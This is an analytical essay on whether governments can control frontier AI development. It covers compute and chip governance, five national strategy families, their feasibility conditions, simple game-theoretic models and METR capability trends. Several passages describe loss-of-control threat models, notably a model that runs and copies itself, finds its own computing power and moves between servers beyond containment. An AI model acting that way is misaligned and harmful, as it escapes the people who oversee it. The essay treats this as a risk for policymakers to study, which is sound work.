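# Can a Government Control Advanced AI Development? The Conditions National Strategies Depend On and How to Judge Them

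## What it means for a government to control AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. A government controls their development to the extent that it can decide whether anyone builds the next system, who builds it, how fast and with what safeguards. A government can regulate how hospitals or employers use AI without controlling the development of frontier systems.

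*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats that lead governments to get involved in AI: a rival state could use it to gain military or economic dominance, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and an AI system could escape human control. A government that mainly fears a rival has reason to hurry, while one that mainly fears losing control of the technology has reason to want everyone to slow down, itself included.

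### From chips to a running model

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centers. During training, software runs text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in numbers of equivalent chips.

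A government can detect the training of a frontier model much more easily than it can find the finished model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run the result. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A government also cannot count on being able to undo the training, because it leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

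Abilities also spread in ways that avoid the expensive part of development. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It requires answers from the original model, which paying customers can often get, but does not require access to its weights. Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall them afterward. In September 2026, OpenAI predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach what was then the frontier.

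Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve their successors, could affect government control more than either. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing the code, running the machines) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging by May 2026. In a recurring test of making a small training program run faster, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, while the version of Claude that Anthropic tested in April 2026 averaged about 52-fold. People still did better at choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it concedes that lines of code overstate productivity. The trend still matters for control, because a model that can do research can advance the frontier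 through inference, the stage that a government would find hardest to watch.

### Where a government can intervene

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces the flow of chips, data, models, money and talent between organisations, on the premise that governments can regulate where supply is concentrated. By that test, chip production is the best place to regulate. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines they need. A government with influence over these firms can limit sales abroad or require a record of every buyer. Sastry and colleagues gave the standard account of why compute is suited to regulation, which *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) condenses into four properties: compute is detectable, sellers can exclude a buyer, officials can count it, and its supply chain is concentrated.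 Ideas and data mostly lack these properties. Controls on compute work far better on new chips than on those already sold and shipped.

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, which inspectors could visit. Many developers rent their computing from cloud providers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to make those providers identify their customers and keep records, much as banks must do to prevent money laundering. The paper also notes that these measures would miss anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on private machines, without using a cloud provider.

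A government can require developers to obtain licences, run safety tests, store weights securely and report accidents promptly. Barnett suggests going as far as resident inspectors, on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government can also forbid a company to sell or publish a finished model. One advantage of a ban on release is that companies have to make themselves known in order to sell. But by then the model exists, its developer may already be using it internally, and a thief may have the weights.

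Research and staff are the least tangible things a government could control. It could restrict work that makes training cheaper, limit publication, or regularly interview researchers about their work. Barnett thinks a secret program would be hard to staff without anyone noticing, because few people can advance the frontier. However, researchers can move abroad, and these controls would be much less effective if AI research were automated.

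### Five kinds of strategy

Published proposals combine these levers in different ways and for quite different ends. Most fall into five families.

In a **national project**, a government directs frontier development and races to gain control over AI worldwide before a rival or a terrorist group has anything comparable. It aims for a lead so large that it can set the terms on which everyone else develops AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an American version and traces it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barnett and Scher oppose the idea and admit that they may have misread some of the people whose scenarios they reconstruct, so their account is best read as a general type rather than as anyone's exact plan.

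Under **pacing**, companies keep developing frontier AI, but deliberately below maximum speed, and the public keeps using existing AI. The aim is to gain time to study new systems, fix security holes and build oversight before more capable AI arrives. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, from 2030 to 2040. The economy still grows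 extraordinarily fast in that scenario, so pacing need not mean stagnation.

**Halt.** States agree to stop frontier development and enforce the halt internationally. Its clearest advocates are Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development on demand, and later to use it. The halt aims to prevent anyone from building a system that people cannot control. It would be temporary, lasting until researchers have justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

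Under **regulated private development**, companies keep building frontier AI, subject to government rules, testing or licensing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a system modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The aim is to keep the benefits of competition while catching dangerous products. AI would become a permanent industry with a permanent regulator, like aviation or medicine. Amodei says that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that tougher measures might then be necessary.

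**Deterrence by sabotage.** States hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them, with anything from covert interference in a training run to a strike on a data center. Hendrycks (who directs the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is meant to make a bid for sole control of superintelligence too risky to attempt. In the resulting standoff, the major powers still compete with AI in their economies and armies, but work together to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that the AI powers are already in this position, but nobody has yet seriously tested this claim about how rivals would behave.

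The families overlap in practice. Barnett observes that slowing or steering development requires largely the same apparatus as halting it, above all the ability to see what large numbers of chips are doing. A government could build much of this apparatus before choosing among those goals. A national project is harder to combine with the others, because a state racing for worldwide control gives its rivals little reason to trust a joint limit.

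### Adoption, execution and effect

People who disagree about whether a strategy is feasible are often answering different questions. The AI Futures Project wrote in a post that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. A reader quoted the post and objected that no law lets anyone do this. Both leave open whether a president would want to give the order and whether the slower pace would make anyone safer.

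Feasibility can be split into three questions: whether the people with authority would choose the strategy (adoption), whether the government could then carry it out (execution), and whether carrying it out would bring about the result its advocates wanted (effect). Execution takes legal power, staff, information and technical means. A strategy can fail on any one of the three questions even if it passes the other two.

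One simple rule would ban anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Barnett builds a plan for restraint around such a threshold, so the difficulties are fairly well known.

Adoption depends on politics. Barnett expects resistance from companies that profit from faster development, investors who have bet on it, a public that may come to depend on AI, and officials who fear falling behind a rival. Some politicians favor pacing development. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace the frontier together. But politicians who support developing the tools for pacing have not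 necessarily agreed to a cap on training.

If the rule passes anyway, inspectors have to know where the chips are, including smuggled ones and those at military sites. They also have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted inference, ideally without seeing everything else a company does. The monitoring technology for this is still mostly at the prototype stage, and Barnett thinks it would need to withstand attack by a hostile state. Ordinary administrative weakness can be just as damaging. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would constrain them only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up. A compute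 limit with too few inspectors would have the same defect. Many proposals do not address enforcement in even this much detail. When OpenAI's leaders called in November 2026 for shared limits on superintelligence, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they did not say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

Even with perfect compliance, the rule can fail because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs *m* times the permitted compute when the rule starts, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the rule keeps that model out of reach for log *m* / log *g* years. A tenfold margin would last about 25 months at the slow estimate and less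 than seven months at the fast one. Developers might also link many small, individually legal clusters into one large training run, or get more ability out of an existing model by letting it run longer on each problem.

A government could respond by lowering the limit or by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett considers some research restrictions necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. Either step improves the effect but weakens execution and political support. A lower limit makes execution harder because smaller clusters must also be inspected, and restricting what scientists may study is likely to reduce political support.

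Whether seven months or 25 months counts as success depends on the rule's purpose. A government that wanted time to patch its power grid and banks against a new kind of cyberattack might be content with either. Both are far too short for a halt meant to last until scientists understand how to control superintelligence.

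## Listing the conditions each strategy depends on

An analyst lists a strategy's conditions by working backward from the end state, the situation that the strategy should bring about. The analyst asks what would have to be true just before that, and repeats the question until the answers describe things a government could do or check today. For example, the end state of a national project is worldwide control, which would take a capability that no rival can resist. If that capability is to come from superintelligence, the project has to build a system that obeys it, before anyone else does, without losing the weights to thieves or the data centers to an attack. It also needs enough chips and a way to bring in AI companies and their researchers.

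The next step is to test each item on the list by supposing that it fails while everything else holds. If the strategy can no longer reach its end state, the condition is necessary. If the strategy only becomes more expensive or less durable, the condition is helpful. Some conditions are alternatives, so any one of them is enough. Others become necessary only when the strategy has to last a long time.

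The list should also include the reasons for adopting a strategy. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), breaks the case behind the employees' statement on pacing into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks. IFP found good evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but much less about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still thought the risks were serious enough to justify some preparation.

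### Three strategies and two unknowns

In December 2024, three analysts published a comparison of strategies for governing powerful AI. Their "cooperative development" is close to regulated private development. Several companies keep building AI under national and international rules, and use it to strengthen defenses such as cybersecurity before attackers catch up. Their "strategic advantage" is a national project run by the US or a small coalition, and their "global moratorium" is a halt.

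They ask how the best choice depends on two unknowns, the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI can fully replace a human remote worker. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. On their ten-point scale of difficulty, current techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, experimental ones at levels 4 to 7, and levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new methods or have no solution.

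If powerful AI is more than 20 years away, the analysts favor cooperative development because ordinary regulation has time to work. If it is less than five years away and alignment is easy or moderately difficult, they lean toward a national project because the pressure to race is strong and dangerous abilities may spread quickly. If alignment is very hard, they favor a halt unless there is a lot of time, because it doesn't matter who builds a system that nobody can control. They also favor a halt when powerful AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

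The analysts separately rank the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments and companies to adopt them. Cooperative development comes first because governments had already introduced reporting requirements and set up AI safety institutes. A national project comes second because the US was investing in domestic chip production and watching AI companies more closely, but had not nationalised any. A halt comes last because proposals for one had made little progress in legislatures. The politics have shifted somewhat since then. Employees of frontier companies have asked for the tools to pace development, and Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project was advocating a temporary pause by the US and China. Neither group can commit a government to a halt, so that strategy probably still ranks last.

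The analysts generously assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle. They assume that good-faith talks with China are possible, that states could coordinate a slowdown if the evidence of danger were strong, and that regulators could write rules that actually compel safety testing. A feasibility judgment should test these assumptions. The comparison instead offers advice on which strategy would be best if a government could carry out any of them, and that advice can mislead. For example, the analysts favor a halt when time is very short, but they also observe that states need time to agree on one and set up enforcement.

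Readers objected that the comparison gives too little weight to the risk of misjudging how hard alignment is. Suppose a successful halt causes a loss of *M* by delaying benefits, while going ahead causes a loss of *L* if alignment turns out to be hard. If the probability that it is hard is *p*, the halt has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *M*/*L*. If the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the delay, any probability above 2% favors the halt. One of the analysts replied that each recommendation assumes a known level of difficulty, and agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a halt. The analyst added that a failed moratorium could be worse than none, a possibility this formula leaves out.

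### Seven ways for a national project to fail

Barnett and Scher come at the problem from the other side, by listing what could go wrong. They give seven ways for an American national project to fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise. Turned around, these are seven conditions:

1. The US has a large enough lead. China might overtake it.
2. Dangerous abilities stay away from terrorists and rogue states.
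3. The project does not start a war. Russia might threaten a nuclear attack to stop it, or the US and China might escalate from sabotage to fighting.
4. The technology keeps improving. Further progress might take more compute than the US owns, or automated research might yield too little.
5. The systems stay under human control. Developers could fail because alignment is hard, or because they rush when it is easy.
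6. Superintelligence gives the US a decisive advantage. It might, for example, be unable to stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons.
7. The government uses its power well. A small group could seize control, or leaders could be so afraid of abuse that they never use the system.

Any one of these failures would prevent the project from reaching its goal, so all seven conditions are necessary. Meeting some of them also makes others harder to meet. A more decisive expected advantage gives a rival more reason to attack before the US obtains it, and hurrying to protect the lead leaves less time for alignment.

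Barnett and Scher then rate four scenarios on four risks. They use "light touch" to mean private development with very little government intervention, which is looser than the licensing Amodei proposes. "Lock-in" means harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
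| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favor a halt, and their ratings lean toward it. They describe the halt as if it works, while allowing that the national project may fail. They list the difficulty of arranging a halt as a drawback, but it does not seem to raise any of the halt's four ratings. They also list ways the national project could fail but give no such list for the halt. Most of one can be drawn from their research questions, and it is about as long. Enough states have to agree to the halt. Inspectors have to find the chips, and better algorithms must not make small hidden clusters dangerous. The agreement has to survive changes of government, which the Iran nuclear deal did not. Whoever controls the world's compute must not abuse that power, and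 researchers have to learn enough for the halt to end safely.

Barnett and Scher openly state the assumptions that a critic might dispute. The first is that a halt is politically and technically feasible, and worthwhile compared with the other options. A critic who doubts this has reason to discount the halt's low risk ratings. They also assume that alignment is hard, and therefore that it makes little difference whether the US or China builds superintelligence first. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would lower the national project's rating for loss of control. Its ratings for war and lock-in would hardly change, because even a project that works perfectly would frighten rivals and concentrate power.

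### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argues that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. The military assumption is demanding because AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and improve very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time.

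According to Katzke and Futerman, the project would create three dangers if all this is true. The first is war, because a rival would see the project as a threat to its own existence. The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped, and the sudden progress that makes it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. The third is that whoever runs the system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

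They can think of only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centers, a lot of electricity and many researchers, which would be hard to hide. Or rivals might think they could still win, but then the race is close and nobody can spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the work through espionage, the US loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

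Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think verification, or checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect and still work.

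That result depends heavily on the numbers, which are only illustrative. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the state that holds back alone gets −50 instead of 0, *p* has to exceed 86%. If winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma after all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes that assumption and finds that an agreement can still hold if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and its burden is low enough for both sides to accept.

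The best reply from supporters of a national project is that even if a race is worse than mutual restraint, China might not hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the US is safer racing. Aschenbrenner goes further and predicts that a government project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* summarises the reasoning that enormous investment will produce AI that can do all mental work, and that such AI will be essential to military competition. The essay treats those premises as believable but disputes that they lead to a government takeover.

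Anthropic makes a more moderate case for staying ahead. It argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules, and that they already have a substantial lead in compute and should not waste it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers. Its argument does not require a race to superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman also distinguish from keeping a general technological advantage.

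Much of the disagreement is about verification. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look so similar. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, since it would need the very largest data centers. A reader commenting on *The Manhattan Trap* replied that progress from economically useful AI to superintelligence is gradual. If so, inspectors would struggle to say where the forbidden project begins. But gradual progress also weakens the case for racing, because it gives rivals time to keep up. The paper's argument is strong against a race for total dominance, but much weaker against keeping a lead to bargain or gain time.

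### A worked example: slowing down while staying ahead

The US could use a lead over China to slow its own frontier research while staying ahead. This strategy succeeds if American progress actually slows for a while and the best American models are still better than the best Chinese ones at the end.

The size of the lead sets the limits. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month. If the leader stops completely when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

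*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

A follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, whereas one that relied entirely on its own research at a steady speed would need six months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Together they imply that the follower initially gets about 80% of its progress from the leader.

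A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. In the same example, keeping that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. The gap may still shrink, leaving less time to react later.

The conditions for this strategy are as follows.

- Officials choose to slow down despite their fear of China (necessary). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits pacing within democracies.
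- The rule covers every American frontier company (necessary). A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so a single exempt company could carry the frontier forward.
- Regulators can observe whatever the rule restricts (necessary, but easier for some rules than others). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, beginning with a temporary pause. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out what officials would need to see for each. Under a pause, they check that no compute goes into improving models. If companies must reserve compute for customers and safety research, officials check how they classify it. If researchers may use only older models, officials check which ones they use. A cap on risk needs outside experts who can estimate the risk itself.
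- The government prepares in advance (helpful for a simple pause, probably necessary for anything more refined). *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that its preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now, though it is unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.
- The US is ahead when the slowdown begins (necessary).
- The slowdown ends before China catches up, or American research stays faster than China's own (necessary, but either will do).
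- American companies keep their weights out of Chinese hands (necessary). A successful theft would close the gap at once.
- China has much less compute (necessary for a year-long stop, helpful for a short one). In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.
- Chinese developers learn less from American models, for instance because companies limit distillation (helpful). This lengthens the catch-up time.
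- China slows down too (helpful). A joint slowdown could last longer, but the strategy does not depend on one.

Even if all the necessary conditions hold, the slowdown could achieve nothing, because the extra time is useful only if safety researchers use it well. Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, and with all compute devoted to safety, this would take about 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so with the 12-month delay the regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. Nobody has measured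 how productive safety research is.

A slowdown can make the world less safe. In some of Gan's simulations, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing. In these, a cap on monthly risk or a rule requiring the leader to use older models for research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Both measures slow the leader most at a late stage, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. A government that cares about global safety therefore has to add a condition about the follower's behavior to the original wording of the strategy.

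### The conditions side by side

The table below applies the same test to all five families of strategy, treating pacing as something the US does alone. The point of no return is a development after which control is no longer feasible. Implementation capacity means the staff, money, information and procedures that an agency needs to carry out a policy.

Deterrence by sabotage has the most unusual requirements. Barnett and Scher explain that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's progress. States must also detect and stop a dangerous project before it gives its owner a decisive advantage.

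| Condition | National project | Pacing by the US alone | Halt | Regulated private development | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action before the point of no return | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| A lead over rivals | Necessary | Necessary | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Secure weights | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary against terrorists, but rivals must be able to see in |
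| Legal power over companies | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful |
| Implementation capacity | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, mostly in intelligence and cyber agencies |
| Rivals' behavior | They must not stop the project by force | Cooperation is helpful | They must agree and comply | Cooperation is helpful | They must back down when threatened |
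| Verification of rivals' activity | Helpful | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful | Necessary, by agreement or by spying |
| Enough progress on alignment | Necessary | Necessary for the delay to be worthwhile | Necessary before development resumes | Necessary | Not needed for the standoff itself |
| Lasting political support | Necessary | Necessary while the slowdown lasts | Necessary, perhaps for decades | Necessary | Necessary |
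| Protection against abuse of power | Necessary | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful |

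## Deciding when a government must act

All five strategies require a government to act before the point of no return, but officials who act very early know little about what they are trying to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and keeping the ability to correct mistakes later.

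Amodei says Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024, when it thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons but could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and left binding rules for later. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and worried that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. Amodei is partly defending Anthropic's own choices, but if the account is right, governments had hardly any time to act after the risks became clear and before their rules fell behind the technology.

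### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they agreed they should. The answer depends on what restraint involves, and Barnett assumes a demanding version in which states ban training runs above a compute limit. They move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers, where hardware checks for tampering and forbidden training. Officials track new chips from the factory to make sure they go only to monitored sites. States also restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let rivals check that they are doing all this. People can keep using existing AI.

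The purpose is to stop anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett defines this broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build one that could, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research could therefore qualify.

Barnett lists, in four groups, fifteen developments that would make this regime harder or impossible to run, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

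| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone learns to defeat the monitoring of chips | Officials lose track of existing chips; officials cannot track new chip production | |
| Strength of the training limit | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods, or running models for longer, make small training runs dangerous |
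| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; its weights become public or thieves take them; a model that can run and copy itself without people gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states do not fear punishment for cheating | Society comes to depend on AI; AI development or world power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

All five developments in the last column concern ideas or software, which people can copy very easily. Most of the reversible ones are political decisions that a later government could change. Reversible developments can still do permanent damage, because one development often leads to another. Barnett also charts these links, and according to that chart, eight of the other fourteen developments could directly cause someone to build a dangerous model. One of the eight is a state's refusal to admit inspectors.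 If the state relents after three years, that doesn't undo the training that went on in the meantime.

The creation of a dangerous model is the most important of the fifteen, because governments would have to police every small cluster that could run it. Barnett thinks governments should at least start monitoring the developer's inference immediately, but admits this could be too late if someone has already copied the weights. A model that could find its own computing power and move between servers would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centers are shielded.

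Barnett finds no clear point of no return on any of these paths. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Researchers also have no reliable way to measure whether a model could by itself set off the development of dangerous successors. A government might learn only afterward that it had passed a point of no return. Barnett therefore wants governments to take fairly cheap steps now: find out where the chips are, keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, make developers report what their models can do, and start talking to rivals.

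The reversibility ratings are the judgments of one researcher, from an institute that advocates a halt. Barnett concedes that governments willing to accept less certainty, for example by relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports, would need less of this apparatus. The finding that nobody can see the point of no return is better supported, because people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI agree that its abilities are hard to measure. But that point could be far away or close, so the finding is a much stronger argument for cheap preparation than for immediate restraint.

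### What it costs to act early

Suppose a government that fails to prepare has a chance *h* each year of permanently losing the option of restraint. If that option is worth *V*, preparing is worthwhile when *hV* is greater than the yearly cost. A chip register that costs 1% of *V* a year is worthwhile if *h* is above 1%. Stopping development outright might cost 30% of *V* a year in lost benefits, so *h* would have to be above 30%. Nobody knows these numbers, but two people who agree on *h* could both support the register and still reasonably disagree about a halt.

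An early halt could also make AI's later progress more abrupt than it would have been without one. The three analysts who sorted strategies by time and difficulty in December 2024 point out that chips might keep improving while research stands still, so developers could run new algorithms on much faster hardware when the halt ended. A halt that began 20 years before anyone could build dangerous AI would give chips a lot of time to improve.

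Starting a national project early could provoke a race. A rival that sees the US put its best companies under government direction has reason to start its own project, and each side then has to hurry because of the other. The analysts warn that if powerful AI is still far off, the project would speed up AI and sharpen the rivalry without bringing a decisive advantage any sooner. They think accelerating does less harm when powerful AI is already close. They also think a government can move fairly easily from regulated private development to a national project or a halt, whereas a national project makes later cooperation much harder because it destroys trust. So a national project raises *h* itself. A government that wants to keep its options open has reason to delay this strategy even while it hurries to register chips.

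Supporters of a national project can reply that waiting might waste a lead that the US will not have again. This objection is serious if the lead is shrinking, but a government can protect a lead without seeking worldwide control.

### How quickly a rule goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, it falls 100-fold in about 4.2 years. At the high end, 60-fold a year, the same drop takes about 1.1 years.

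Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 GPUs three months to train today, and a cautious legislature sets the limit at a hundredth of that, 1,000 GPUs for three months. If the limit stays fixed, a developer could legally train the model after 4.2 years at the slow rate, or 1.1 years at the fast rate. To keep the original margin, the regulator would have to cut the limit every year by two-thirds at the slow rate, or by 98% at the fast rate. If the limit is written into the law itself, the legislature would have to amend the law for each cut.

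The limit would soon be impractical to lower any further. After a second 100-fold fall, 8.4 or 2.2 years from the start, ten GPUs could train the model. Running the model takes a cluster of about that size, so training would be as hard to police as inference. Better chips would make this happen sooner. But some algorithmic improvements may work only at large scale, a possibility that *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises in a different argument. If so, limiting the size of training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective.

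AI can also advance a long way between the passage of a law and the day it takes effect. The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

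Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long when the rules began. Rules written with a model that can manage 27 hours of work in mind would then apply to a successor that could manage 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Even if the doubling time were 7.2 months, horizons would grow almost sixfold.

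### How much time is left

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its individual measurements of time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a 10% error in either direction in the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would grow between 23-fold and 47-fold in 18 months. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that changes the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

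Forecasters have struggled even with this much data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought that forecast was much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The new 27-hour figure is close to her January guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

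A bigger dispute is whether success on such tests carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons in real work would take about 18 months to reach today's extrapolations at METR's growth rate, which is roughly the delay before the draft law's rules take effect. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would give governments more time.

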